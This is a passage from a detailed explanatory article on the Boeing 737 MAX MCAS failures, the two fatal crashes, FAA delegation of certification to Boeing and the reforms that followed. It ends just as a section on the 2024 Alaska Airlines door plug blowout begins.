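The rating of major depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would notice the movement, start to respond within three seconds, and then trim away the remaining force on the column. If the stabilizer kept moving, it assumed they would follow the memorized runaway-stabilizer procedure, which includes using the cutout switches. FAA guidance supported these assumptions, and KNKT describes them as standard in the industry.

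The simulator moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not reproduce the sensor failure that might cause the movement, so the pilots faced none of the distractions that a false angle-of-attack reading can create. On a 737, such a reading also affects the airspeed and altitude displays and can set off the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to undo each movement before the next one began. There was also some evidence that a slow response could be disastrous. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a 10-second test scenario, flown by a Boeing test pilot, with a "catastrophic" outcome.

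Boeing did not do a fault tree analysis of mistaken MCAS activation, because its process required one only for hazardous or catastrophic failures. Its rating of that failure also made it acceptable to rely on one angle-of-attack vane. Boeing told investigators that the stick shaker had activated 25 times on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. That is about one event per 10 million hours. This rate is far below the limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major failure and close to the limit for a hazardous one. But if Boeing had rated mistaken activation as catastrophic, it could not have relied on a single vane, however rarely vanes failed.

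KNKT also calculated a failure rate from the MAX's own record. The fleet had flown about 500,000 hours when the first aircraft crashed, which is a million hours of vane use with two vanes per aircraft. One failure in that time suggests a rate too high for a hazardous failure, but a single event is weak evidence of a rate. At the older 737s' rate, there would have been about a 5% chance of at least one failure over the same period.

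### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Flight tests showed that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speeds. Slower air exerts less force on the stabilizer, so MCAS had to move it farther to have the same effect. In March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing raised the limit on this movement to 2.5 degrees at low speed. At high speed, the limit was 0.65 degrees, almost the same as before.

The original version of MCAS had also required a high g-force, as in a tight turn. Boeing dropped this condition because an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without a high g-force. After that, a false reading from one vane was enough to trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

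The higher limit also made the pilots' reaction time more important. KNKT reports that the stabilizer moved 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, the original MCAS would have reached its limit after 2.2 seconds, within the three seconds Boeing allowed for pilots to react. The new version could keep moving the stabilizer for more than nine seconds. If the pilots did not correct the trim between activations, two activations could move the stabilizer to its nose-down limit, compared with seven under the old design.

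Boeing reviewed the hazard rating and left it unchanged. It reasoned that high speed was still the more dangerous case and that MCAS's limit there had barely changed. Boeing told investigators that it had evaluated the low-speed version in a simulator and rated a mistaken activation as minor, but KNKT found that no simulator test had let MCAS move the stabilizer by the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's comparison also considered only one activation at a time, although repeated activation made the low-speed version so dangerous.

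### Why the FAA did not review the whole system again

Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the change before their certification flights and sent the agency an updated description of the system. But it did not update the stabilizer safety assessment, where an FAA flight control specialist would have looked for the consequences of a failure.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found the same split within the FAA. According to Courthouse News, the engineers certifying the aircraft did not learn of the changes, although staff involved in flight testing did. The inspector general's report, quoted by Insurance Journal (2020), blamed poor communication within the FAA and between the agency and Boeing. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) puts more of the blame on Boeing for failing to submit certification documents about the more powerful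 MCAS.

Even complete documents might not have prompted a full review, because Boeing had described MCAS in pieces. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). Someone reading only about the stabilizer might not have considered how a faulty vane would affect the cockpit displays, while a specialist in those displays might have known nothing about the stabilizer.

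The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on. Early in the project, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's ODA, or about a third. By 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the inspector general put the later figure at 87% and said the delegated plans included the flight control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS.

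The delegated plans included a new function that could move the stabilizer without a pilot's command. This mattered more than the percentage delegated, which alone does not show that the FAA delegated too much, since designees had done most certification work for decades. Even if the FAA had kept those plans, its engineers might have relied on the outdated safety assessment and approved the 0.6-degree version without knowing that Boeing had replaced it.

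Foreign regulators had less time to find the problem. Indonesian officials visited Boeing's factory near Seattle from April 3 to 12, 2017, while teams from Malaysia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates conducted similar reviews. Boeing's presentation covered MCAS. The Indonesians asked for more time and identified nine additional requirements, on subjects like bilingual signs and landing on water, but none was specifically about MCAS.

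### How MCAS stayed out of the manuals

Boeing wanted the FAA to require no more than level B training, which needs no simulator, for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls this a design objective of the MAX program. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines, a major customer, $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

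In March 2016, the month it expanded MCAS, Boeing proposed leaving the system out of the flight crew manual and the list of differences that pilots had to learn. It argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that pilots should never encounter it in normal flying, and that existing procedures already covered a failure. The regulations also call for manufacturers to omit information that is not directly related to airworthiness or under the crew's control. The FAA accepted the proposal, but KNKT found no formal record of the reasons in the minutes of their meetings. The final training report, published in July 2017, did not list MCAS among the differences.

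There is a reasonable case for short manuals, because pilots can't memorize every function of an airliner and a long description may make it harder to find the few facts they need in an emergency. Pilots might not have needed to know about MCAS if its failure had looked like any other runaway stabilizer.

An MCAS failure looked different from a typical runaway, in which the stabilizer keeps moving. MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later, so the pilot seemed to have regained control each time. Pilots were also used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself, because an older function, the Speed Trim System, moved it during normal flight. When Boeing rated the hazard, it assumed that pilots would recognize the failure and use the right procedure, but training for the MAX neither mentioned MCAS nor reviewed the runaway stabilizer procedure.

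A software mistake also deprived pilots of a warning message. Boeing had intended the message, AOA DISAGREE, to appear when the two vanes gave different readings, as it did on the previous 737, but it did not work on the aircraft in the first crash. According to KNKT, neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed during certification that the software did not match the system's description.

### Lion Air flight 610

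The first aircraft to crash was a few months old and belonged to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On October 26, 2018, warning flags appeared on the captain's speed and altitude displays during a flight from China. The fault came and went over the next two days. On October 28, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor.

The replacement sensor fixed the original fault but introduced a worse one, because its readings were about 21 degrees too high. Xtra Aerospace, a US repair company, had worked on the sensor in 2017. KNKT concluded that the company had probably calibrated it incorrectly, perhaps because a switch on the test instrument was in the wrong position. The company had no written instructions for the instrument, and the local FAA office had accepted its use without noticing that they were missing.

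The engineer in Denpasar should have found the error by moving the vane and checking the readings. Boeing and the NTSB later showed that this test would have exposed a badly aligned sensor. The engineer said the sensor had passed but did not record the readings, and photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft. Investigators could not establish whether the engineer had done the test properly.

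#### The flight before the crash

That evening, another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The stick shaker started as they left the ground and continued for the whole 96-minute flight. The captain compared the instruments, realized his were wrong and handed control to the first officer. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down.

An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided that the stabilizer was running away and turned off its motor with the cutout switches. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand. They found this solution after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations.

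The pilots then flew on to Jakarta, because none of the three checklists they had used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had records of 30 flights since 2001, across its various models, in which the stick shaker had activated. This flight was one of only five that had continued to their destination.

The captain recorded the airspeed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log, and a warning light for the system that adjusts the feel of the controls. He did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. He also filed a safety report saying that the Speed Trim System was "running to the wrong direction", but nobody in the safety department processed it until office hours the next day. The manager on duty received an account of the flight but did not think it urgent. Mechanics in Jakarta therefore did not know that the crew had struggled to control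 the aircraft, or how they had regained control.

#### The accident flight

Flight 610 left Jakarta early on October 29 with 189 people on board. Its pilots were experienced, the captain with about 6,000 flight hours and the first officer with about 5,200, but neither knew about MCAS. The cockpit voice recorder captured no discussion of the aircraft's earlier problems.

The stick shaker started almost immediately. When the flaps came up, MCAS activated for the first time and moved the stabilizer for about 10 seconds. The captain responded to the force on the column within two seconds by pulling back, but he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had finished. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond by trimming the aircraft.

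The crew extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS for a while. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer had trouble finding it. Shortly after he began reading it, the crew retracted the flaps again. According to the flight data recorder, MCAS then activated 21 times in just over five minutes, and the crew trimmed the nose back up after each activation. The captain kept the aircraft under control this way but did not tell the first officer that he had to keep trimming.

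The captain then asked the first officer to take control. The first officer trimmed for only a few seconds at a time, so the stabilizer moved farther toward nose down with each activation. He pulled on the column with a force that reached 103 pounds, over the 75 pounds that the regulations allow for a short effort with both hands. The recording ended 66 seconds after the captain's request. Everyone on board died in the crash in the Java Sea, and an Indonesian diver died during the recovery.

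The crew's own difficulties contributed to the crash. Instructors had previously noted that the first officer had problems handling the aircraft and that the captain needed to improve his teamwork. The crew reported a flight control problem but did not declare an emergency, and air traffic control then gave them eight heading changes. Yet the previous crew, which had a third pilot in the cockpit, had also needed several minutes to identify the cause. KNKT deliberately did not rank the nine contributing factors it listed, which included Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the single vane, the faulty repair and the incomplete maintenance log.

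### The FAA's risk estimate between the crashes

On November 7, 2018, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that required airlines to add instructions for runaway stabilizer trim to the flight manual (FAA, *Joint Authorities Technical Review*, 2019). Boeing separately told airlines about MCAS and began work on new software.

In an analysis dated December 3, 2018, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. That would be one every two or three years if the fleet flew for 30 to 45 years. The estimate became public a year later, at a congressional hearing.

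If the fleet grew to 4,800 aircraft and each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 432 million hours in total. A failure that occurred once every billion hours, the certification limit, would cause 0.4 accidents on average over that time. Fifteen accidents would be about 35 times as many.

The FAA nevertheless let the MAX keep flying, and the short-term risk looked small by its own estimate. Fifteen accidents in 432 million hours is about one every 29 million hours. If 300 aircraft each flew 250 hours a month while Boeing spent six months on a fix, they would fly 450,000 hours, and the chance of another crash would be less than 2%.

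The weakness of this reasoning was the estimated rate. If the estimate was right, the one crash the fleet had already had in about 500,000 hours would also have had less than a 2% chance of happening. The FAA could treat that crash as bad luck, or expect the new instructions to prepare the next crew better, but it had little evidence for either. The inspector general later found that the agency's response generally followed its risk assessment process, according to HSToday, but that did not make the estimate reliable.

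### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On March 10, 2019, another MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Shortly after takeoff, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed 15.3 degrees. The stick shaker started, and when the autopilot disengaged, MCAS pushed the nose down.

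This crew used the cutout switches, as the new instructions required. But they had left the engines at takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. Near the end they appear to have switched the electric trim back on, probably to raise the nose. They trimmed only briefly, and MCAS activated again.

Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS as the probable cause in their final report in December 2022, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a central part but thought the report neglected the crew. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's argument that correct use of the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". France's accident investigation agency also wanted more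 about the crew's performance, according to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023).

The investigators also disagreed about the sensor. Ethiopia blamed electrical faults that it said dated from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the vane. It also called the complaint in Ethiopia's report about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had given the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. Ethiopia left the NTSB's comments out of its report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself.

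Each side had something at stake, because Ethiopia's government owned the airline and the United States was home to Boeing and the regulator that had approved the MAX. The French agency's support makes it harder to dismiss the criticism that the Ethiopian report neglected the crew. Still, although a crew could have recovered, it doesn't follow that an ordinary crew probably would have. Aviation Week notes that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots written instructions but had not required formal training. Reading about the cutout switches did not prepare pilots to use them at high speed, close to the ground, with the stick shaker going.

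### The grounding

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the EU followed on March 12. The FAA waited until March 13, when it said satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities between the two crashes. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes, act only once for each high reading, and leave pilots enough elevator control to overcome it. It also corrected the AOA DISAGREE message, and the FAA required simulator training. In 2019, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, according to a later FAA announcement.

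Several separate checks had let the problem through, for different reasons:

| Check | What it saw | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Design approval | The original MCAS, its hazard rating and, in flight tests, its greater range | The effect of repeated activation together with false instrument readings and alarms |
| Production approval | New aircraft built to the approved design | The danger in the design itself, which factory inspections could not reveal |
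| Repair and airline maintenance | A recurring instrument fault on the Lion Air aircraft | The badly calibrated replacement sensor and, because the log was incomplete, the previous crew's struggle for control |
| Airline safety reporting | A report that the automatic trim had run the wrong way | The need to investigate before the aircraft flew again |
| Pilot training evaluation | An aircraft that normally handled much like the previous 737 | Pilots' need to know about MCAS and practice responding to its failure |

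## What investigators concluded about delegation

Within two years of the grounding, four official US inquiries examined how the FAA had approved the MAX. They largely agreed about what had happened but not about whether delegation was to blame.

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led the review, whose 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Elaine Chao, then secretary of transportation, appointed five aviation safety specialists to the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, which published its *Official Report* (2020). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months. The Transportation Department's inspector general published a timeline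 of events in June 2020 and an audit in February 2021.

| Inquiry | Main evidence | Remit | Conclusion about delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Briefings, and two weeks with certification documents held by Boeing | The flight control system, its approval and related pilot training | Acceptable if the FAA stays closely enough involved, which it did not do with MCAS |
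| Special Committee | Six months of meetings with the FAA, Boeing, Airbus, unions and trade groups | To improve the certification process, without finding fault | Effective, and worth keeping with some improvements |
| House committee | Five hearings, two dozen official interviews, whistleblowers and about 600,000 pages of records | The conduct of both Boeing and the FAA | Excessive, with built-in conflicts of interest |
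| Inspector general | FAA and Boeing records and interviews | The FAA's performance | Poorly supervised, with too little independence for unit members |

The different remits explain part of the disagreement. The Special Committee hoped that people would speak more freely if it wasn't looking for someone to blame. But it did not examine Boeing's internal messages, some of which had just become public. Reporters were told that this was not the committee's "purview" (MarketBeat, *Group finds aircraft approval process safe despite crashes*, 2020).

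That choice affected what the Special Committee could learn. The committee described MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System, which had a long record on earlier 737s. According to the House committee, Boeing employees had agreed in June 2013 to describe MCAS that way because calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The day after the Special Committee delivered its report, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Chao that the report fell short (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell to Chao*, 2020).

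The House investigators had access to much more of Boeing's correspondence, but they read it knowing how the crashes had happened. An email about MCAS that looks like an obvious warning now may have been one of hundreds of technical questions an engineer handled that month. The investigators also worked for one political party, although most of their evidence came from Boeing's and the FAA's records.

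Together, the inquiries suggest four explanations for the failure: delegation itself, weak supervision by the FAA, information that Boeing withheld, and mistaken assumptions that FAA engineers might have shared. The remedy depends on which of these mattered most. For example, if FAA engineers would have made the same assumptions, keeping the work at the FAA would have changed little.

### The case for keeping delegation

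The Special Committee defended delegation partly on the usual grounds of staffing and expertise. The FAA had about 7,500 private designees but only about 1,340 employees in the branch that certifies aircraft, and the committee thought engineers who join the agency gradually lose touch with new technology.

The committee also rejected the description of delegation as "self-certification". The ODA administrator must have worked with the FAA on similar projects for at least five years, and engineers in the unit need eight years of increasingly responsible engineering work. Some decisions always stay with the FAA, including special conditions and findings of equivalent safety. Regulators in Canada and Europe also use forms of delegation.

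Congress had repeatedly told the FAA to delegate more. A 2018 law, which President Trump signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash, called for progress toward "full utilization" of delegation. If the FAA had kept more work for itself, it would have gone against the wishes of the legislators who set its budget.

On the MAX, the FAA initially kept 58 of the 93 certification plans and 67 of the 129 flight test plans. It handed the plans covering MCAS over to Boeing only after several years of design review, so FAA engineers had time to question Boeing's original hazard rating and its reliance on a single angle-of-attack vane. This is good evidence against the idea that Boeing approved MCAS without FAA review. It is weaker evidence about the more powerful 2016 version, which Boeing introduced when the FAA was already handing over more of the work.

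The committee's argument from the safety record is less convincing. It noted that US airline deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019, while delegation expanded. But 1996 was an exceptionally bad year, in which the ValuJet 592 and TWA 800 crashes alone killed 340 people. The US figures also exclude the 346 deaths on the MAX, because both aircraft belonged to foreign airlines. Even so, if company engineers had routinely approved dangerous designs, several decades of heavy delegation should have produced many more accidents like the MAX crashes.

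The committee warned that dismantling the system could make flying less safe. But it recommended that the FAA and industry address concerns about pressure on unit members, and that the agency clarify when its specialists and unit members may talk directly. It also thought that FAA staff needed different skills to supervise an organization than to supervise one engineer.

### What unit members knew and did not pass on

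The House committee found several cases in which unit members knew something important about the MAX and apparently did not tell the FAA. One had agreed with the 2013 plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system. Four knew about the simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS.

In 2015, a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane. In 2016, one raised concerns about repeated activations and false vane readings, but Boeing did not resolve them. Another knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft whose AOA DISAGREE message did not work. The committee acknowledged that not every failure to report these problems broke FAA rules.

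These cases are stronger evidence against the way Boeing's ODA worked than against using company engineers. The unit members, who represented the FAA, knew about the problems because they worked at Boeing. An FAA engineer in a government office might never have heard of the simulator test. But the unit members kept what they knew inside the company, so the agency did not benefit.

Boeing's procedures discouraged unit members from taking questions directly to the FAA. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a member with a difficult question first had to try to settle it within the ODA. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only to better understand a method of compliance that the agency had already documented, and the member then had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation. Under those rules, an engineer with a vague worry about how pilots might react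 would have had trouble raising it with the FAA.

#### The 2016 survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its unit members about pressure from the rest of the company, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80% of that group had perceived it in more than one situation. About 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

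The House staff sometimes write "undue pressure" and sometimes "potential undue pressure", so the 39% may include situations respondents were unsure about. People who had felt pressure may also have been more likely to respond. If Boeing had about 1,500 unit members at the time, as it did in 2019, about a third of them took part and roughly 200 reported pressure. That would be about 14% of the whole unit even if nobody else had felt pressure.

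Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, but this is not reassuring if many were afraid to do so. Respondents blamed the pressure on heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role as FAA representatives and company experts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also saw signs of undue pressure, and the FAA had required corrective action based on its own interviews with unit members.

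None of this establishes that pressure made anyone approve a design that broke the rules. Moving the work to the FAA might not have removed the pressure. In a draft 2020 survey of the agency's aviation safety staff, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report safety issues.

### Weak supervision by the FAA

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 people, only 24 of whom were engineers. At the start of 2020, Boeing had 1,004 unit members in engineering, or about 42 for each FAA engineer in the office. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner families, and some were new engineers with little certification experience.

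The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety. It thought that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and that more involvement by the agency would probably have led to a safer design. It also observed that the FAA had let Boeing's ODA accept many certification plans, which did not appear to be common at other companies. These plans set out how a company will show compliance, so the FAA gave up a chance to influence the work before Boeing did it.

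The panel believed that a more involved FAA would have changed the design. This can't be tested, but the timing of Boeing's submissions gives it some support. Boeing submitted its hazard assessments around the time the FAA authorized the official flight tests, much too late for the agency to influence the design. Even then, the FAA received a summary, while important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal documents.

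In his 2021 audit, the inspector general also found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's engineers had trouble balancing certification with supervision, and the agency had not yet adopted a system for focusing on the greatest risks at Boeing. His 14 recommendations included better guidance for integrating new technology into old designs and stronger protection for unit members.

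Hiring more engineers would solve only part of the problem if their managers overruled them. The House committee described disputes in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including one over lightning protection on the 787. In the draft staff survey, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43% thought the FAA delegated too much.

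The FAA also accepted Boeing's argument that fitting the MAX with a modern crew alerting system would be impractical and expensive. Such a system ranks warnings by urgency and might have made the alarms in both crashes less confusing. The FAA itself granted this exception, so delegation does not explain it.

### What the criminal case showed about withheld information

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing avoided a trial by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided how much training MAX pilots needed.

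Those staff had understood that MCAS worked only in a narrow set of high-speed conditions. In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, learned that it could also operate at much lower speeds. He messaged a fellow pilot that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted that the two pilots then kept the information from the training specialists, who left MCAS out of their final report.

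This is strong evidence that withheld information contributed to the gap in training. But the FAA had not delegated the training evaluation. A regulator that keeps a decision can still get it wrong if it relies on the company to describe the product. The deception also does not explain why MCAS used only one vane. Boeing had made that choice years earlier, and FAA flight-test staff knew about the low-speed version.

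Prosecutors accused Forkner of deceiving the FAA to defraud Boeing's airline customers. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had failed to tell him about the change to MCAS. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours.

The acquittal means prosecutors did not prove their case against Forkner beyond reasonable doubt. It does not establish that the FAA had the right information. If his defense was correct, Forkner, the chief technical pilot, did not know how the system worked while he was explaining it to regulators, which would point to poor communication within Boeing. No jury tested the company's admission, and Boeing had good commercial reasons to settle.

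In May 2024, the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In May 2025, the department agreed to drop the charge in return for commitments worth about $1.1 billion. O'Connor doubted that the agreement provided enough accountability but concluded that he could not block it, and he dismissed the case that November. Relatives of the victims asked an appeals court to intervene.

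Some information was hard to use even though Boeing had not hidden it. The description of MCAS was fragmented, partly because Boeing had revised many of the previous 737's certification documents instead of writing new ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA refuse such descriptions. It also thought Boeing should have presented MCAS to the FAA as new. Boeing's engineers did not consider it new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already used a different version.

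### Assumptions that FAA engineers might have shared

An FAA engineer might well have given the original MCAS the same hazard rating as Boeing did, because FAA guidance supported Boeing's assumptions about pilots. According to the Special Committee, FAA inspectors agreed with Boeing that an MCAS failure would look like a runaway stabilizer, and FAA rules did not require tests that combined a mechanical failure of MCAS with human error.

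What the FAA did after the Lion Air crash supports this view. In January 2019, it began its first detailed review of MCAS. Its staff already knew that MCAS had been involved in a fatal accident, but a draft dated February 8 concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations, according to the House committee. The FAA had not finished the review when the second crash happened, and it never did. The House committee argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules needed to be fixed.

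The Joint Authorities Technical Review found some weaknesses that independent engineers might have noticed even if they accepted the FAA's guidance. One was in how Boeing calculated whether a hazardous failure met the limit of 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions, so a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would pass. The reviewers said this was not standard and that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

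Boeing also did not update its analysis of combined failures when it added MCAS, because it had already rated what it considered the worst case as catastrophic. In that case, one angle-of-attack vane stopped working and the other gave false readings. As a result, Boeing did not consider how much more dangerous false readings from a single vane had become.

Boeing had also departed from its own safe-design instructions, which called for removing a hazard or designing protection against it before relying on pilots to respond. An FAA specialist who shared Boeing's assumptions about pilots could still have asked why the company had not connected the second vane. Shared assumptions therefore explain the original hazard rating better than they explain everything that followed.

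### Was the MAX exceptional?

The battery failures that grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 are a useful comparison. The FAA had recognized that large lithium-ion batteries were new to airliners, and in 2007 it wrote nine special conditions for them. Boeing considered what would happen if a cell short-circuited internally. In a 2006 test, engineers drove a nail into a cell, which gave off smoke but did not catch fire, and Boeing concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells.

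In January 2013, the effects of an internal short circuit spread through the battery of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. The NTSB concluded in 2014 that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of such a short circuit. Boeing's designees and FAA engineers had both reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission.

The FAA knew that the 787's battery technology was unusual and its engineers took part in the review, but they missed the same danger as the company. The NTSB did not attribute the failure to deception. The case therefore supports the view that a regulator can share a manufacturer's mistaken assumptions. It also suggests that the MAX was not a unique lapse, although the MAX's consequences were far worse. Nobody died in the 787 battery failures, and the FAA grounded the plane nine days after the Boston fire, whereas the MAX kept flying for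 more than four months after the Lion Air crash.

Pressure on unit members also extended beyond the MAX. In August 2020, the FAA proposed fines of $1.25 million over allegations that Boeing had exposed unit members at its 787 factory in South Carolina to undue pressure or interference.

Two troubled designs from one manufacturer cannot show how often delegation fails. Boeing used earlier forms of company delegation to certify the 777-300ER in the early 2000s, and that aircraft has had an excellent safety record. But it contained less new technology than the 787, so its record may reflect an easier task more than who checked the work.

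### What Congress changed in 2020

After the Special Committee's report came out, the two Democrats leading the House investigation said they would introduce a bill to take away some or all of Boeing's authority to help approve its own aircraft, according to MarketBeat. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it.

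Since January 2022, a company that designs aircraft, engines or other equipment has needed the FAA's approval for each new member it chooses for its ODA unit. The Act also requires the FAA to assign unit members advisors at the agency they can consult.

**Critical features.** The Act requires the FAA to check a company's assumptions about human behavior before delegating most findings on airliner features whose failure could be "hazardous" or worse. This rule would have covered MCAS, because Boeing had rated a mistaken activation as "hazardous" in extreme maneuvers. If Boeing had rated it no worse than "major" in all conditions, the rule might not have applied. The check therefore depends partly on a rating that the company proposes.

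The Act also created a duty for companies to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and to report later changes that would materially alter that description. The requirement to report changes closely matches what went wrong when Boeing expanded MCAS. The FAA can fine companies that break the rule, and it must revoke the airline transport pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these systems or changes on a manufacturer's behalf.

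The Act makes it illegal for supervisors at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's official work. Interference includes harassment, threats and other duties that conflict with that work. The definition is less likely to cover ordinary schedule pressure, which Boeing's unit members described in 2016.

The Act also set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could not approve an airliner without a modern crew alerting system. The deadline arrived before the FAA had approved the last two versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10. In December 2022 Congress exempted them, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements, including a further check on angle-of-attack readings. Supporters of the exemption argued that having different alerting systems across versions of the 737 might confuse pilots. The same argument for keeping the aircraft alike had earlier helped Boeing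 avoid the newer system.

### The 2024 expert panel

The 2020 Act also required an independent panel to examine the safety culture and ODAs of airliner manufacturers. The FAA named 24 members, including people from airlines, unions, manufacturers and NASA, and an aerospace engineer whose sister had died in the Ethiopian crash. They reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and interviewed more than 250 people. Their report, published in February 2024, contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

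The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had adopted a safety management system, but many employees did not understand their part in it, and the procedures were complicated and kept changing. Some employees doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. The panel also thought that pilots had too little influence on design and that Boeing had weakened the role of its human factors specialists.

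Boeing had reorganized the management of its ODA unit since the MAX crashes. The panel thought this had made interference less likely but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and who would be laid off first.

Interviews on this scale are a good way to learn whether employees feel able to speak up, which an inspector cannot easily tell from a procedures manual. They are less useful for judging whether fear has affected particular safety decisions. The panel did not recheck a sample of unit members' findings, so it could not say how many were wrong.

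Some of the reforms are now in place. The FAA (2022) described how it was acting on the Special Committee's recommendations, including those on delegation. It has since required major manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, as the committee had urged, and has rewritten its instructions for supervising ODAs. In 2022 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the five the company wanted, so it could check the improvements sooner. It granted another three years in 2025.

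Problems with interference continued. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for a range of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that it could be delivered on schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not meet the required standards.

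## The 2024 door plug blowout and control of Boeing's production

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing through 14,830 feet with 177 people on board. The rush of air threw open the cockpit door, pulled the shirt off a 15-year-old passenger and carried belongings out of the hole. Flight attendants saw empty seats beside the hole and believed that several passengers had fallen out, but everyone was still on board. The pilots returned to Portland and landed 14 minutes after the blowout. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

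The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Twelve stops hold the plug in against the cabin pressure. It can come out only if it first slides up past them, which four bolts prevent. All four were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. According to Boeing's engineers, either of the two lower bolts alone would have held the plug in place.

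The design therefore allowed for one or even several missing bolts. But opening the plug requires removing all four, so a single lapse can leave it with none.

### How the bolts went missing

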